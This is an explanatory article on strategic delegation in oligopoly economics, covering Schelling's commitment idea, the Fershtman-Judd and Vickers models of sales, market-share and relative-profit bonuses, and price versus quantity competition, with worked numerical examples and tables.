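# Strategic delegation: when committing to objectives other than profit helps a firm compete

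## Why a firm might gain by binding itself

Strategic delegation is the practice of handing decisions to an agent with a different objective in order to change how others behave. The idea comes from the economics of oligopoly, where there are so few sellers that each has to consider what the others will do. In the standard case, an owner who cares only about profit hires a manager and pays them partly for something else, such as sales. In this literature, a manager's objective is whatever their pay rewards. Rivals who know about the pay scheme expect the firm to behave differently and adjust their own behaviour, and the owner can earn more profit than by rewarding the manager for profit alone. John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas gave the idea its usual form in papers of 1985 and 1987. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, traces the underlying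 idea back to the economist Thomas Schelling.

The result is in tension with a familiar argument about competition. Economists usually model a firm as a profit maximiser, and when critics object that real managers don't maximise profit, the classic reply is that it makes no difference. In Milton Friedman's version, a business that acts as a well-informed profit maximiser would, even if only by habit or luck, prospers and grows, while one that doesn't loses resources and eventually closes. The surviving firms therefore behave as if they maximised profit. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had already described this kind of selection, but with a weaker test. A firm survives by making some profit, which requires being better than its actual competitors, and its motives are irrelevant. But if only results count, the argument has a gap, because the firm with the highest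 profit could be one whose manager is not trying to maximise it.

Fershtman and Judd (1987) concluded in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that when a few large firms compete and their managers know one another's incentives, profit-seeking owners will almost never tell their managers to maximise profit. A monopolist would, leaving aside complications such as risk-sharing and hidden information. The difference arises because "maximising profit" can mean either choosing the most profitable action given what everyone else is doing, or setting up the firm so that it ends with the most profit once everyone else has reacted to the set-up. The two are the same for a monopolist, or for a wheat farmer too small for other farmers to watch, but they may differ for one of two airlines on a route.

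### Schelling on commitment

A commitment is a step taken in advance that limits or changes one's later choices and is hard to undo. Such a step can help the person who takes it, though it may seem that it can only hurt, since a person with more options can always ignore the extra ones. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he realized this as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though he had not read the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work, before he published it.

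Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) states the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000 and can say that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has only made some of his own options worse, and he never pays the penalty because he never uses those options.

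The bet works only if the seller sees it before committing to a price of his own. If he has already bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale. The bet must also be hard to undo, and Schelling noticed that contracts are weaker here than they look. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the third party has good reason to accept, since he collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000.

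An agent can take the place of the bet, and Schelling described two ways of using one. The first is to give the agent fixed instructions. A board of directors might authorise its representative to pay at most $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for several months. The second is to use an agent with incentives of its own. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car is not very convincing, because a lawsuit is a nuisance, but an insurance company will more plausibly go to court without being ordered to, because it has a reputation to protect in all its later cases. Strategic delegation grew out of this second use. Its appeal for a business is fairly clear, because a manager with the right incentives can still respond to news about costs and demand, which an agent with fixed instructions cannot do.

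Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) describes commitment as a "strategic move" that works by changing what the other side expects. Committing gives a party the equivalent of moving first, but no physical or legal control over the other side, who still makes the final decision. Schelling distinguished this from a threat, which fixes how one will respond to the other side's move and so only makes sense when the other side has yet to act.

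### Two firms choosing how much to make

In a small example, firms A and B sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 60 minus their total output. Economists call this quantity competition, or the Cournot model. If A makes *a* units and B makes *b*, A earns *a* × (60 − *a* − *b*).

If A makes slightly more, it earns the price, 60 − *a* − *b*, on each extra unit, but it also lowers the price on the *a* units it was already selling. The gain and the loss balance at *a* = 30 − *b*/2. This is A's best reply, the output that earns A the most given B's output. Likewise, B's best reply is *b* = 30 − *a*/2.

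A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the others. Here the only pair of outputs that fits both formulas is 20 and 20. The price is 20 and each firm earns 400. (They could do better together. At 15 units each, the price would be 30 and each would earn 450, but then either firm would gain by expanding.)

Now suppose A chooses its output first, B sees that choice, and A cannot change it. If A makes *a* units, B's most profitable response is to make 30 − *a*/2, which leaves a price of 30 − *a*/2. A therefore earns *a* × (30 − *a*/2), which is largest when *a* is 30. B then makes 15, the price is 15, A earns 450 and B earns 225. Economists call A a Stackelberg leader and B the follower.

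B might try to avoid this by announcing that it will make 20 units whatever A does. If A believes the announcement, A's best reply is 20, and B's best reply to that is also 20, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is not very convincing, because if A made 30 anyway, B would earn 200 by keeping its word and 225 by cutting back to 15. The game theorist Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection rules out such plans by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if all goes to plan. When A moves first, the only outcome that meets this requirement is A making 30 and B making 15. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) credits Schelling's analysis of credible commitments with inspiring Selten's concept.

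B should also doubt what A itself says. Suppose A merely says that it will make 30, and B believes it and makes 15. A's best reply to 15 is 22.5, which would earn it 506.25, so A would rather break its promise. B can work this out, so it doesn't believe A, and both firms make 20. A has an advantage only if it can't cut back, even though cutting back would raise its profit.

| Situation | A makes | B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
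|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| A commits to 30, B adjusts | 30 | 15 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| A makes 30, B stays at 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| A promises 30, B believes it, A cuts back | 22.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 506.25 | 337.50 |
| Both commit to 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, each firm has committed to the leader's output and neither earns a profit, much like Schelling's stalemate over the house. Even when only A commits, the firms' joint profit falls from 800 to 675. A takes profit from B, and buyers get a lower price.

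A firm can commit itself to a high output more effectively by investing than by announcing a price or quantity, because it cannot take the investment back and the investment changes what it will want to do later. Firms can reverse prices and quantities too easily for either to commit them to much, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) observes in its survey of the economist Jean Tirole's work. The Academy's 2005 survey gives the example of an expensive plant that makes each additional unit cheap to produce. The plant may well raise the firm's average cost, but competitors can see that the firm will want to produce a lot, and the profit it gains when they pull back can outweigh the extra cost.

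A manager's contract can serve a similar purpose without the firm having to build anything. Fershtman and Judd argued that each owner, by setting a manager's incentives, can act as a Stackelberg leader towards the other firm's manager, and that owners use this opportunity to reward sales when firms compete on quantity.

### When one firm's push makes another retreat

All of this depends on B making less when A makes more. In the example, each extra unit from A lowers B's best reply by half a unit. Their outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm does more, its rival's best reply is to do less. Choices are strategic complements when the rival's best reply is to do more too. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), which showed that the distinction helps determine whether an aggressive move brings a firm strategic benefits or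 costs.

Prices are the usual example of strategic complements. In price competition, or the Bertrand model, firms with differing products each set a price, and if one cuts its price, the others generally do best to cut theirs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers an investment that lowers a firm's production costs. The investment makes the firm "tougher", since it will now tend to charge less. A rival that is in the market to stay responds by cutting its own price, and both firms' profits tend to fall. The firm may therefore do better to invest less and keep its costs high, though it may want to invest more if it hopes to keep the rival out altogether. Committing to be aggressive, for example through a cost-cutting investment, can thus help a firm in one industry and hurt it in another.

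### Three effects of a commitment

A's gain of 50 in the quantity example is the difference between two larger amounts. If B stays at 20 units while A expands from 20 to 30, the price drops to 10 and A's profit drops from 400 to 300. This loss of 100 is the direct cost of the commitment. A's original output was already its best reply to B's 20 units, so no change in A's output could have brought a direct gain.

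Then B cuts its output from 20 to 15. The price rises by 5, so A earns an extra 150 on its 30 units. This gain comes from the change in the rival's behaviour, and it is the only reason the commitment raises A's profit.

An owner would nearly always want to make at least a small commitment, because it costs little direct profit and the rival's reaction is worth much more. If A commits to 21 units instead of 20, the direct cost is just 1, since the profit curve is almost flat close to a best reply. B responds by making half a unit less, which raises the price by 0.5 and is worth 10.5 to A. As A commits to more units, the direct cost grows faster than the benefit, and A has nothing more to gain by going past 30.

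The remaining effect comes from how customers and trading partners respond to the commitment. It is zero in the example, where buyers follow a fixed demand curve and don't care how either firm makes its decisions. Suppose instead that A's commitment to 30 units reassures buyers who worry about shortages, so they are willing to pay A 2 more per unit. A then earns another 60, even though B's behavior doesn't change. The effect can also be negative, if the commitment makes a firm slower or less flexible in ways its customers dislike.

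A commitment can help even when there is no rival to influence. In Schelling's house example, the buyer's whole benefit from committing comes from the seller. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents a well-known argument about central banks as another case of strategic commitment. Firms and trade unions set prices and wages based partly on the monetary policy they expect. Voters can therefore be better off with an independent central banker whose preferences differ from theirs than with a politician who would act in the public interest at every moment, because people set wages and prices differently when they know who will be in charge.

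A self-imposed limit can be profitable because of its effect on rivals or its effect on customers. The two are easy to confuse in practice, but only the first depends on rivals knowing about the limit. A monopolist can profit from a guarantee that its customers value, and so can a firm whose rivals never hear of the guarantee. A rise in profits after a firm binds itself is therefore not by itself evidence of strategic delegation. One would also have to show that its rivals knew about the commitment and changed their behavior because of it.

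## Sales objectives when firms compete in quantities

In the two-firm example, a firm that could commit to 30 units would earn 450 instead of 400. A pay contract can create the same commitment, but the other owner can write one too. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, started from the observation that people may get an outcome they prefer by letting an agent with different preferences decide for them. In his example, a monopolist faces a possible entrant. The monopolist earns most if the entrant stays out, but once the entrant comes in, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting it, so a threat to fight isn't believable. Delegating the decision to a manager who would fight may deter the entrant.

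Fershtman (1985), in *Managerial incentives as a strategic variable in duopolistic environment*, applied similar reasoning to two firms already in the market. According to Fanti, Gori and Sodini in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, each firm either maximised profit or adopted a compromise, in which an owner who wanted profit and a manager who wanted sales agreed on output. Fershtman found that the firms that compromised could earn more profit. Vickers used a simpler arrangement, a bonus for each unit sold, which is the easiest to solve.

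### Solving the game backwards

As before, the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing. Each firm now has an owner, who wants profit, and a manager, who chooses output. First, the owners simultaneously set bonuses of *x* per unit for A's manager and *y* per unit for B's. Then the managers, who can see both contracts, simultaneously choose how much to make. Each tries to maximise a score equal to the firm's profit plus the bonus times the number of units.

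The score isn't the manager's pay. If it were, the scheme would be absurdly expensive, since a bonus of 12 on 24 units comes to 288, which turns out to be the firm's entire profit. Fershtman and Judd assume that a manager receives a fixed sum plus some share of the score, and that the owner adjusts the fixed sum until total pay matches what the manager could expect elsewhere. The bonus then changes what the manager tries to do without changing what the manager costs. (It makes no difference in their model if managers propose the pay schemes and owners choose among them, provided that enough managers compete for each job.)

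To solve the game one starts with the last stage. A's manager values each unit at *x* more than its price, so the manager's best reply is *a* = 30 + *x*/2 − *b*/2. For B's manager it is *b* = 30 + *y*/2 − *a*/2. Solving the two together gives

*a* = (60 + 2*x* − *y*)/3 and *b* = (60 + 2*y* − *x*)/3,

and the price is (60 − *x* − *y*)/3. If A's owner adds 3 to the bonus, A makes 2 more units, B makes 1 fewer, and the price falls by 1.

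The owners can work this out before they choose. A's profit is the price times A's output, or (60 − *x* − *y*)(60 + 2*x* − *y*)/9. A slightly larger bonus for A's manager raises A's output twice as fast as it lowers the price, so the gain from selling more equals the loss from the lower price when output is twice the price. A's profit is therefore highest at *x* = 15 − *y*/4.

If B's owner offers no bonus, A's owner should therefore offer 15. A then makes 30 units, B makes 15, and their profits are 450 and 225. These are the Stackelberg leader's and follower's results, even though the managers choose quantities at the same time, because A's owner sets the contract before they choose.

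But B's owner can respond to A's bonus of 15 with a bonus of 11.25, the best reply, which raises B's profit from 225 to about 253. A's owner would then prefer to cut A's bonus to about 12.2, and so on. The only pair of bonuses that neither owner wants to change is 12 and 12. Fershtman and Judd call such an outcome an incentive equilibrium. Each firm makes 24 units, the price is 12, and each earns 288.

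### The owners' dilemma

Both owners would have been better off if neither had made this offer. The table shows the profits when each owner offers either nothing or 12 per unit, with A's profit first.

| | B's owner offers no bonus | B's owner offers 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner offers no bonus** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **A's owner offers 12** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

A's owner earns more by offering the bonus whatever B's owner does. A's owner earns 448 instead of 400 if B's owner doesn't offer it, and 288 instead of 256 if B's owner does. The same is true for B's owner, so both offer it and each earns 288, when each could have had 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Allowing other bonuses doesn't help the owners, because the best reply, 15 − *y*/4, is above zero against any bonus a rival might sensibly offer.

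A firm gains from a bonus, relative to ordinary competition, only while its rival fails to respond, so it would be odd to call the equilibrium bonus a profitable strategy. Once the rival has a bonus, though, a firm earns more with one than without, much as it is better to have a lawyer when the other side has one.

The buyers do gain. They get 48 units at a price of 12 instead of 40 units at 20. Consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay, rises from 800 to 1,152. This is an increase of 44%, the figure that Ritz gives for any market with straight-line demand and two equal firms. The owners together lose 224 and the buyers gain 352, so the total gain is 128. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, stated the result in terms of how the market behaves: when owners choose their managers' incentives,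 firms competing in quantities come closer to perfect competition than the Cournot model predicts. (With price competition they come closer to collusion.)

### Rewarding revenue

In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers are scored on a weighted mix of profit and revenue rather than given a bonus per unit. The owner chooses the weight on profit, α, and revenue gets the remaining 1 − α. Because profit is revenue minus cost, the mix equals revenue minus α times cost. A manager whose α is 0.6 therefore chooses output as if the firm's costs were 60% of their actual level.

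If each unit costs *c*, ignoring a fraction 1 − α of the cost has the same effect as a bonus of (1 − α)*c* per unit. Suppose the price is 90 minus total output and each unit costs 30. The first unit could again sell for 60 more than it costs, so this is the earlier game with 30 added to every price. The owners want the equivalent of a bonus of 12 per unit, so they leave 12 of the 30 out of their managers' objective, which makes α 0.6. The managers act as if a unit cost 18, each firm makes 24 units, the price is 42, and profits are 288 as before.

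Now suppose the price is 70 minus total output and each unit costs 10. The gap is still 60 and the owners still want a bonus of 12, but a manager who ignores costs has an effective bonus of only 10. The owners have to set α at −0.2 to get the other 2, so revenue counts for 120% and the manager's score falls if profit rises while revenue stays the same. The manager then behaves as if each unit came with a subsidy of 2. In general, when costs are equal, the equilibrium α is 1 − (*m* − *c*)/(5*c*), where *m* is the price at which nobody would buy and *c* is the unit cost. It is negative when *m* is more than six times *c*.

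The owner still wants only profit even when the manager's incentives put a negative weight on it. When costs are low, a small penalty on profit produces the right output. If costs were zero, as in the original example, revenue and profit would be identical, so no mixture of them could make a manager more aggressive, though a bonus per unit would still work.

A contract isn't necessary either. Fershtman and Judd mention that an owner could hire someone already known to be inclined the right way, and Ritz makes the same point about overoptimistic managers. A manager who overestimates the price by 12 would make the same choices as one with a bonus of 12 per unit.

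Vickers had already analysed a game in which every owner sets a manager's incentive. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward managers for revenue instead of output, and may not know demand or costs when they write the contracts. Fershtman and Judd also showed how these contracts change as the number of firms grows.

### From one firm to many

Suppose *n* firms sell the same product under the original conditions, with a price of 60 minus total output and zero costs. If one firm makes an extra unit, its rivals' managers cut their combined output by (*n* − 1)/*n* of a unit. That is half a unit with two firms and nine-tenths of a unit with ten. Total output therefore rises by only 1/*n* of a unit, and the price falls by 1/*n*.

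An owner wants the firm to expand output until the price of one more unit equals what the firm loses on the units it already sells. That loss is the firm's output divided by *n*, so its output must be *n* times the price. If all *n* firms do this, total output is *n*² times the price. Since the price is also 60 minus total output, it equals 60/(*n*² + 1), and each firm produces 60*n*/(*n*² + 1).

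A manager with a bonus stops expanding when the price plus the bonus equals the firm's output. So the owner has to set the bonus equal to output minus price:

bonus = 60(*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1).

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) give this formula in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, using a general gap between demand and cost instead of 60. They credit the game to Vickers.

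| Firms | Bonus | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Profit per firm with no bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 288 | 400 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 108 | 225 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 26.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 29.8 |

Without bonuses, the price with *n* firms would be 60/(*n* + 1). Comparing the two formulas shows that *n* firms with bonuses produce the same price as *n*² firms without them. For example, two firms with sales bonuses produce the same price as four profit-maximising firms, and three produce the same price as nine.

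The bonus is zero for a monopolist, who has no rival to influence. It also shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, even though rivals then react more, cutting their output by nearly as much as a firm expands its own. With many firms, each is tiny and the price is barely above cost, so an owner has little profit to gain from influencing rivals, and a very small bonus is enough to gain it. Fershtman and Judd link this to the textbook model of perfect competition, where a firm that departs from profit maximisation loses money. They conclude that owners will reward something other than profit only in oligopolies, so one shouldn't expect managers' incentives to change steadily in one direction as an industry becomes more concentrated.

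### Why not simply order an output?

A bonus seems an indirect way to get a manager to make 24 units, since the owner could order the manager to make that many. Fershtman and Judd considered this possibility, and it nearly overturns their result.

Suppose everyone knows demand and costs in advance, and each owner can either offer a bonus or fix the firm's output in the contract. If B's owner fixes output at 20, B's manager has no discretion, so A's owner can't make B produce less. A's best response is also to produce 20, so it is an equilibrium for both owners to fix output at 20 and earn 400 each. Two bonuses of 12 are still an equilibrium too. If B's manager has a bonus of 12, A's owner can earn 288 either by offering 12 or by fixing output at 24, and no other contract earns more. But both owners earn more in the first equilibrium, so they would presumably choose it. Fershtman and Judd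 accept this and say that without uncertainty their equilibrium loses much of its appeal.

Under uncertainty, a manager ordered to produce a fixed quantity can't adjust output to market conditions. Suppose the price equals either 40 or 80, with equal chances, minus total output, and only the managers learn which before they choose. If both owners order 20 units, each firm earns nothing in the weak market and 800 in the strong one, an average of 400. If A's owner instead tells the manager to maximise profit while B stays at 20, A's manager makes 10 units in the weak market and 30 in the strong one, raising A's average profit to 500. With straight-line demand, even slight uncertainty about the size of the market makes a flexible manager more profitable than a fixed order, so the two orders of 20 are no longer an equilibrium.

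However, a manager who is free to respond to demand will also respond to the rival firm. Once A's manager is flexible, B's owner has a reason to offer a bonus, and then A's owner does too. They end up at 12 each, with an average profit of about 332, less than the 400 they would have averaged with two rigid orders. I find this the most convincing part of the theory's defence, though it works against the owners, because rivals can exploit the same discretion that makes a manager worth employing.

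When costs are uncertain, a contract that rewards revenue also pushes the manager to expand output most when costs are high and the profit margin is thin, which is when the owners want the smallest push. In the market where the price is 90 minus total output, suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 21 or 39. Owners who knew that both firms' costs would be 21 would want the equivalent of a bonus of 13.8 per unit, but only 10.2 if they knew both would be 39. However, they have to choose one weight, α, for all cases. If α is 0.6, the manager ignores 40% of the cost, which is equivalent to a bonus of 8.4 per unit when the cost is 21 and 15.6 when it is 39.

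Owners respond to uncertainty about costs by putting more weight on profit. Under Fershtman and Judd's formula, that weight is about 0.66 if the two firms' costs are unrelated and 0.65 if they always rise and fall together, compared with 0.6 under certainty. Correlation between the firms' costs therefore moves owners further from profit maximisation, though only slightly in this example. Uncertainty changes the weight because the incentive is tied to costs. If owners used a bonus per unit instead, the best bonus with straight-line demand would depend only on the average cost, and here it would still be 12.

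### Bonuses for market share and relative profit

A sales bonus makes a manager produce more at every level of the rival's output, but it doesn't change how much the manager cuts output when the rival expands. In the example, the manager still cuts output by half a unit for every extra unit the rival makes. An owner would prefer a manager who cut less, because the rival's owner would then gain less from being aggressive.

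Suppose each manager cuts output by *s* units when the rival makes one more. An extra unit from A then lowers the price by 1 − *s*, so A's owner wants A to produce more until the price equals (1 − *s*) times A's output. With two identical firms, each makes 60/(3 − *s*) units. That is 24 units when *s* is a half, and it falls towards the ordinary Cournot level of 20 as *s* approaches zero.

Ritz showed that a bonus for market share lowers *s*. An extra unit adds less to a firm's share the more the firm already sells, so the manager's reward for expanding falls quickly, and the manager responds less to the rival's actions. Competition is milder than with sales bonuses, even though market-share bonuses reward managers for taking customers from each other. Consumer surplus rises by 34.6% over the Cournot level instead of 44%. In *A note on strategic delegation*, Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn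 likewise found that market-share bonuses lead to higher profits than sales bonuses, but lower profits than no bonuses.

Fershtman and Judd had left out pay that depends on a rival's results. They argued that a firm knows its own figures better than its rival's, and that rewarding a manager for raising a competitor's profit might be illegal because it would help the firms collude. Later economists studied the opposite case, in which the manager is judged on the firm's own profit minus some fraction of the rival's. The more units the rival makes, the more a lower price hurts it, and a manager who benefits from that harm is less willing to cut output when the rival expands. In the example, both owners choose to subtract a third of the rival's profit, and *s* is then also a third.

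| What the owners reward besides profit | Units given up per extra rival unit | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output or revenue | 0.50 | 24 | 12 | 288 | 1,152 |
| Market share | 0.41 | 23.2 | 13.6 | 315 | 1,077 |
| Profit relative to the rival | 0.33 | 22.5 | 15 | 337.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 800 |

In the last row the managers still react to each other, but no owner is using the reaction.

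The sales bonus does badly if owners can choose the type of bonus before its size. An owner who rewards market share against a rival who rewards sales gets about 56% of the market and a profit of about 346, while the rival earns 270. An owner who rewards relative profit does better still. Under the best relative-profit contract against a rival who rewards sales, the manager maximises the firm's profit lead over the rival. This manager makes 30 units whatever the rival does, so the rival's owner gains nothing by rewarding sales. The firm earns 450 and the rival earns 225.

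Jansen, van Lier and Van Witteloostuijn (2009) compared all four systems in *On the impact of managerial bonus systems on firm profit*. Fanti and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that relative profit is clearly the best choice, whatever the rival chooses. Other economists then argued that the best choice could depend on how similar the firms' products are, a claim that Jansen, van Lier and Van Witteloostuijn rejected in *Managerial bonus systems in a differentiated duopoly*. The owners still face their dilemma, but they are drawn to a different contract and lose less.

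### Firms that can escape the dilemma

The dilemma is certain only when the firms are alike. In the earlier market, where the price is 90 minus total output, let A's unit cost be 30 and B's be 45. Without revenue incentives, A would make 25 units and earn 625, and B would make 10 and earn 100. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, A makes 36 and earns 648, and B makes 6 and earns 18. A's owner is better off than under ordinary competition, even though both owners use the same kind of contract. This requires a fairly large cost gap. If B's cost were 36, both firms would lose from the contracts, although A's share of output would still rise from about 58% to 63%. Fershtman and Judd count this shift towards the cheaper producer as an efficiency gain on top of the lower price.

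An advantage in quality can work the same way. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) studies managers who act as if their product were less interchangeable with the rival's than it is, either because they believe it or because their pay depends partly on relative profit. Suppose an extra unit of either product lowers the other's price by 90% as much as its own, and the keenest customers would pay 10% more for A's product than for B's. According to the paper's formulas, A then earns about 5% more when both firms use such managers than when neither does, while B loses about a third of its profit. The usual dilemma returns if the products are much less alike or the difference in quality is very small.

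The order of moves matters too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the managers choose their outputs one after another, with all the contracts already public. With two firms and no bonuses, the manager who moves first would make 30 units and that firm would earn 450. With bonuses, the second firm's owner offers 20 per unit and the first firm's owner offers none. The first manager, knowing that the second will produce heavily, makes only 20 units, and the second makes 30. The first firm earns 200 and the second earns 300. Choosing output first is now a disadvantage, because the second firm's owner committed to a bonus before either manager chose an output.

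All of these models assume that the owner alone decides the manager's pay. Fanti and colleagues object that executives usually negotiate it, and that a manager may want a heavier weight on sales than the owner does. Earlier work had found that under sales contracts, every firm earns less profit when managers have more bargaining power. Fanti and colleagues then let owners choose the type of contract, expecting to bargain over its terms. They found that, depending on the managers' bargaining power, owners may avoid these bonuses altogether or choose sales bonuses where the earlier theory predicted relative profit. This seriously qualifies the argument that every owner will use a bonus, which depends on the owner being able to choose its size.

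### The cost of holding back

When firms compete in quantities, an objective other than profit helps a firm only if it makes the firm more aggressive. If A's owner charged the manager 12 for every unit instead of paying a bonus, A would make 12 units, B would make 24, and the price would be 24. A's profit would fall from 400 to 288, and B's would rise to 576.

*Moral Geometry* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in which a "Kantian" firm competes with an ordinary one. The Kantian firm chooses its output by asking whether it would want both firms to expand or contract in the same proportion. This rule is met only when total output is at the monopoly level, 30 in the example. The ordinary firm produces more as the Kantian firm cuts back, and both firms' rules are met only when the ordinary firm makes all 30 units and the Kantian firm makes none.

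If both owners charged their managers 15 per unit, each firm would make 15 units and earn 450, which maximizes their combined profit. But if only B's owner were bound to that charge, A's owner would do best to offer a bonus of 18.75 per unit. A would then earn about 703 and B about 70.

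## Restraint when firms compete in prices

When firms compete by setting prices, a rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own, so an owner can gain from having a manager who prices less aggressively. When firms choose quantities instead, a firm that restricts its output loses sales to a rival that expands.

Suppose firms A and B now sell similar but distinct products, such as two brands of coffee, which again cost nothing to make. Each firm sets a price and sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If A raises its price by 1, A loses two units of sales and B gains one of them.

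If A charges *p* and B charges *r*, A earns *p* × (12 − 2*p* + *r*), which is largest when *p* = 3 + *r*/4. So when B charges 1 more, A's best reply is to charge 0.25 more. B's higher price sends customers to A, so A gains more from raising its own price, because it collects the increase on more units and loses no more customers than before. If both firms maximise profit, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

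Suppose A commits to a price *p* before B chooses. B replies with a price of 3 + *p*/4, so A earns *p* × (15 − 1.75*p*). A's best price is about 4.29, and B then charges about 4.07. A earns 32.14 and B earns 33.15.

As in the quantity game, the commitment has a direct cost. If B kept its price at 4, charging 4.29 would lower A's profit by 0.16. But B raises its price by 0.07, which adds 0.31 to A's profit, so A gains about 0.14 overall.

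That gain is less than half of one per cent of A's profit, so even a small cost of committing would cancel it. The gain is larger when the products are closer substitutes. If a firm's sales rose by 1.5 units instead of 1 when its rival charged 1 more, committing would raise A's profit by nearly 3%.

### Why the rival gains more

A's restraint adds 0.14 to A's own profit and 1.15 to B's, about eight times as much. B gains more because it benefits from A's full price rise without giving anything up, whereas A has to charge more than its best reply to get a much smaller price rise from B.

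When two such firms are alike, the one that commits to its price first earns less than the other. Van Damme and Hurkens (2001) give a simple argument for this in *Endogenous Price Leadership*. B could copy A's price of 4.29, and both would then earn 33.06. B prefers to undercut A slightly, so B must earn more than 33.06. The undercutting takes customers from A, so A must earn less than 33.06. A still earns more than 32, because it could have earned 32 by committing to the ordinary price of 4 and chose not to.

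Each firm would therefore like the other to commit. If both wait, nobody has committed and both earn 32, so each would then rather have gone first. Van Damme and Hurkens asked which firm gives way when one has lower costs and either can set its price early or late. There are two plausible equilibria, one with each firm as leader, and they chose between them using risk dominance, a criterion that favours the equilibrium that is less risky for players who are unsure what the other will do. Waiting is riskier for the low-cost firm, so it leads and the high-cost firm gets the better position. (A firm that could change its prices only after slow human approval might likewise find itself leading.)

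However, Amir and Stepanova showed in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival gains more by moving first than by following.

### Paying managers to sell less

Instead of fixing a price, A's owner can get the same result by charging the manager for each unit sold, the reverse of a sales bonus. With a charge of *t* per unit, the manager's best reply becomes 3 + *t*/2 + *r*/4. If only A's owner does this, the best charge is about 0.54, and the prices are again 4.29 and 4.07.

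B's owner can make the same offer, and this time both owners benefit. In the incentive equilibrium each owner charges about 0.55 per unit, both firms price at about 4.36, and each earns 33.32. The table shows the firms' profits, A's first, when each owner charges either nothing or 0.55.

| | B's owner makes no charge | B's owner charges 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner makes no charge** | 32, 32 | 33.17, 32.14 |
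| **A's owner charges 0.55** | 32.14, 33.17 | 33.32, 33.32 |

Each owner does better by charging, whatever the other does, just as each did better by offering the sales bonus in the quantity game. But here both owners end up richer when both charge.

This depends on A's manager remaining free to respond to B. If A had fixed its price at 4.29, nothing B did could have changed that price, so B's owner would have had no reason to restrain B's manager, and A would have earned 32.14. A manager who pays a charge per unit still raises A's price when B raises its own. This gives B's owner a reason to restrain B's manager too, and A's profit rises to 33.32. In the quantity game, rivals exploited the manager's discretion at the owner's expense, but here it encourages them to compete less aggressively.

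The contracts give the owners only about a third of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. If both firms charged 6, each would earn 36. But a firm's best reply to a price of 6 is 4.5, which would earn it 40.50 and leave the other firm with 27.

Fershtman and Judd proved the general result for two firms with straight-line demand, when a firm's own price affects its sales more than its rival's price does. Every owner puts a weight above 1 on profit and a negative weight on revenue, so the manager acts as if costs were higher than they are. Suppose each unit costs 3 to make, and demand rises just enough to leave the rest of the example unchanged. The weight on profit is then about 1.18, and the managers behave as if a unit cost 3.55. Fershtman and Judd describe the extra weight as the owner's tax on the manager's spending on inputs. They and Sklivas both found that the contracts move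 prices towards the collusive level.

The theory also requires weaker assumptions here than in the quantity game, where it relied on uncertainty to explain why owners wouldn't simply order fixed outputs. If two owners in the price game order their managers to charge 4, each earns 32, less than with incentive contracts, so they have no reason to prefer fixed orders even without uncertainty. Fershtman and Judd concluded that their theory may apply better to markets with differentiated products.

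### The same outcome from prices and quantities

The results so far suggest that owners should make their managers tough when firms choose quantities and soft when they choose prices. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) complicates this rule by showing that the market outcome can be the same in both cases.

In their model, owners use relative-profit contracts, which can put a positive or negative weight on the rival's profit. In the coffee example, owners choose a weight of one third when managers set prices, so each manager cares somewhat about the rival's profit. When managers choose quantities, owners choose a weight of minus one fifth. In both cases the price is 4.50 and each firm earns 33.75.

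| What managers choose | No special incentives | Charge or bonus per unit | Weight on rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 4.00 (profit 32) | 4.36 (profit 33.32) | 4.50 (profit 33.75) |
| Quantities | 4.80 (profit 34.56) | 4.42 (profit 33.51) | 4.50 (profit 33.75) |

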